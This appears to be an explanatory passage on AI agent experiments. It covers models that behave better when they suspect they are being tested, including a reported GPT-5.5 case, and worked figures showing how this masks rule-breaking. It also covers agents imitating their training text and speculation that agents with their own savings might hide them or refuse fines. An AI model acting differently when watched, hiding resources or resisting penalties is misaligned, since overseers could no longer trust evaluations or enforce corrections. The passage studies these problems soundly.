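Findings about a model's conduct are harder to interpret if the model suspects a test. OpenAI reports that such awareness has already affected the results of tests that measure how well models behave. When Højmark and colleagues simply told GPT-5.5 what a grader and a user each preferred, the model treated the choice as a test and sided with the user. They trained beliefs into the models partly to avoid this.

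Invented figures show how misleading the effect could be. Suppose a model breaks a rule 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 20% of cases, it breaks the rule about 16% of the time overall. If a newer model with the same two rates suspects a test in 80% of cases, its overall rate is below 6%. The newer model looks much safer, although it has only become better at recognising tests. Better behaviour would also lower the overall rate, so that rate alone can't show whether a model behaves better or just recognises more tests.

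The agents in these experiments are also a narrow sample of minds, because all of them learned from human writing. Vaid suggests that this is one reason they follow their group as people do. Hadfield and Koh point out that language models were trained on economics textbooks, so a model that responds sensibly to a fine may partly be imitating the agents in those books. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about minds with a quite different origin, though better evidence about the agents people are building now. Even among these agents, Vaid found results as far apart as 94% and zero.

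The agents in the experiments had very little of their own to lose. A simulated firm forfeited its profit, but the firm disappeared when the run ended, and the model kept none of the earnings. The model's response to fines shows that it can play a business that cares about money. An agent with savings it could use for its own goals might be easier to deter, or it might work harder to hide those savings or refuse to pay. Firms in the simulated market could not resist, because a program deducted each fine automatically.
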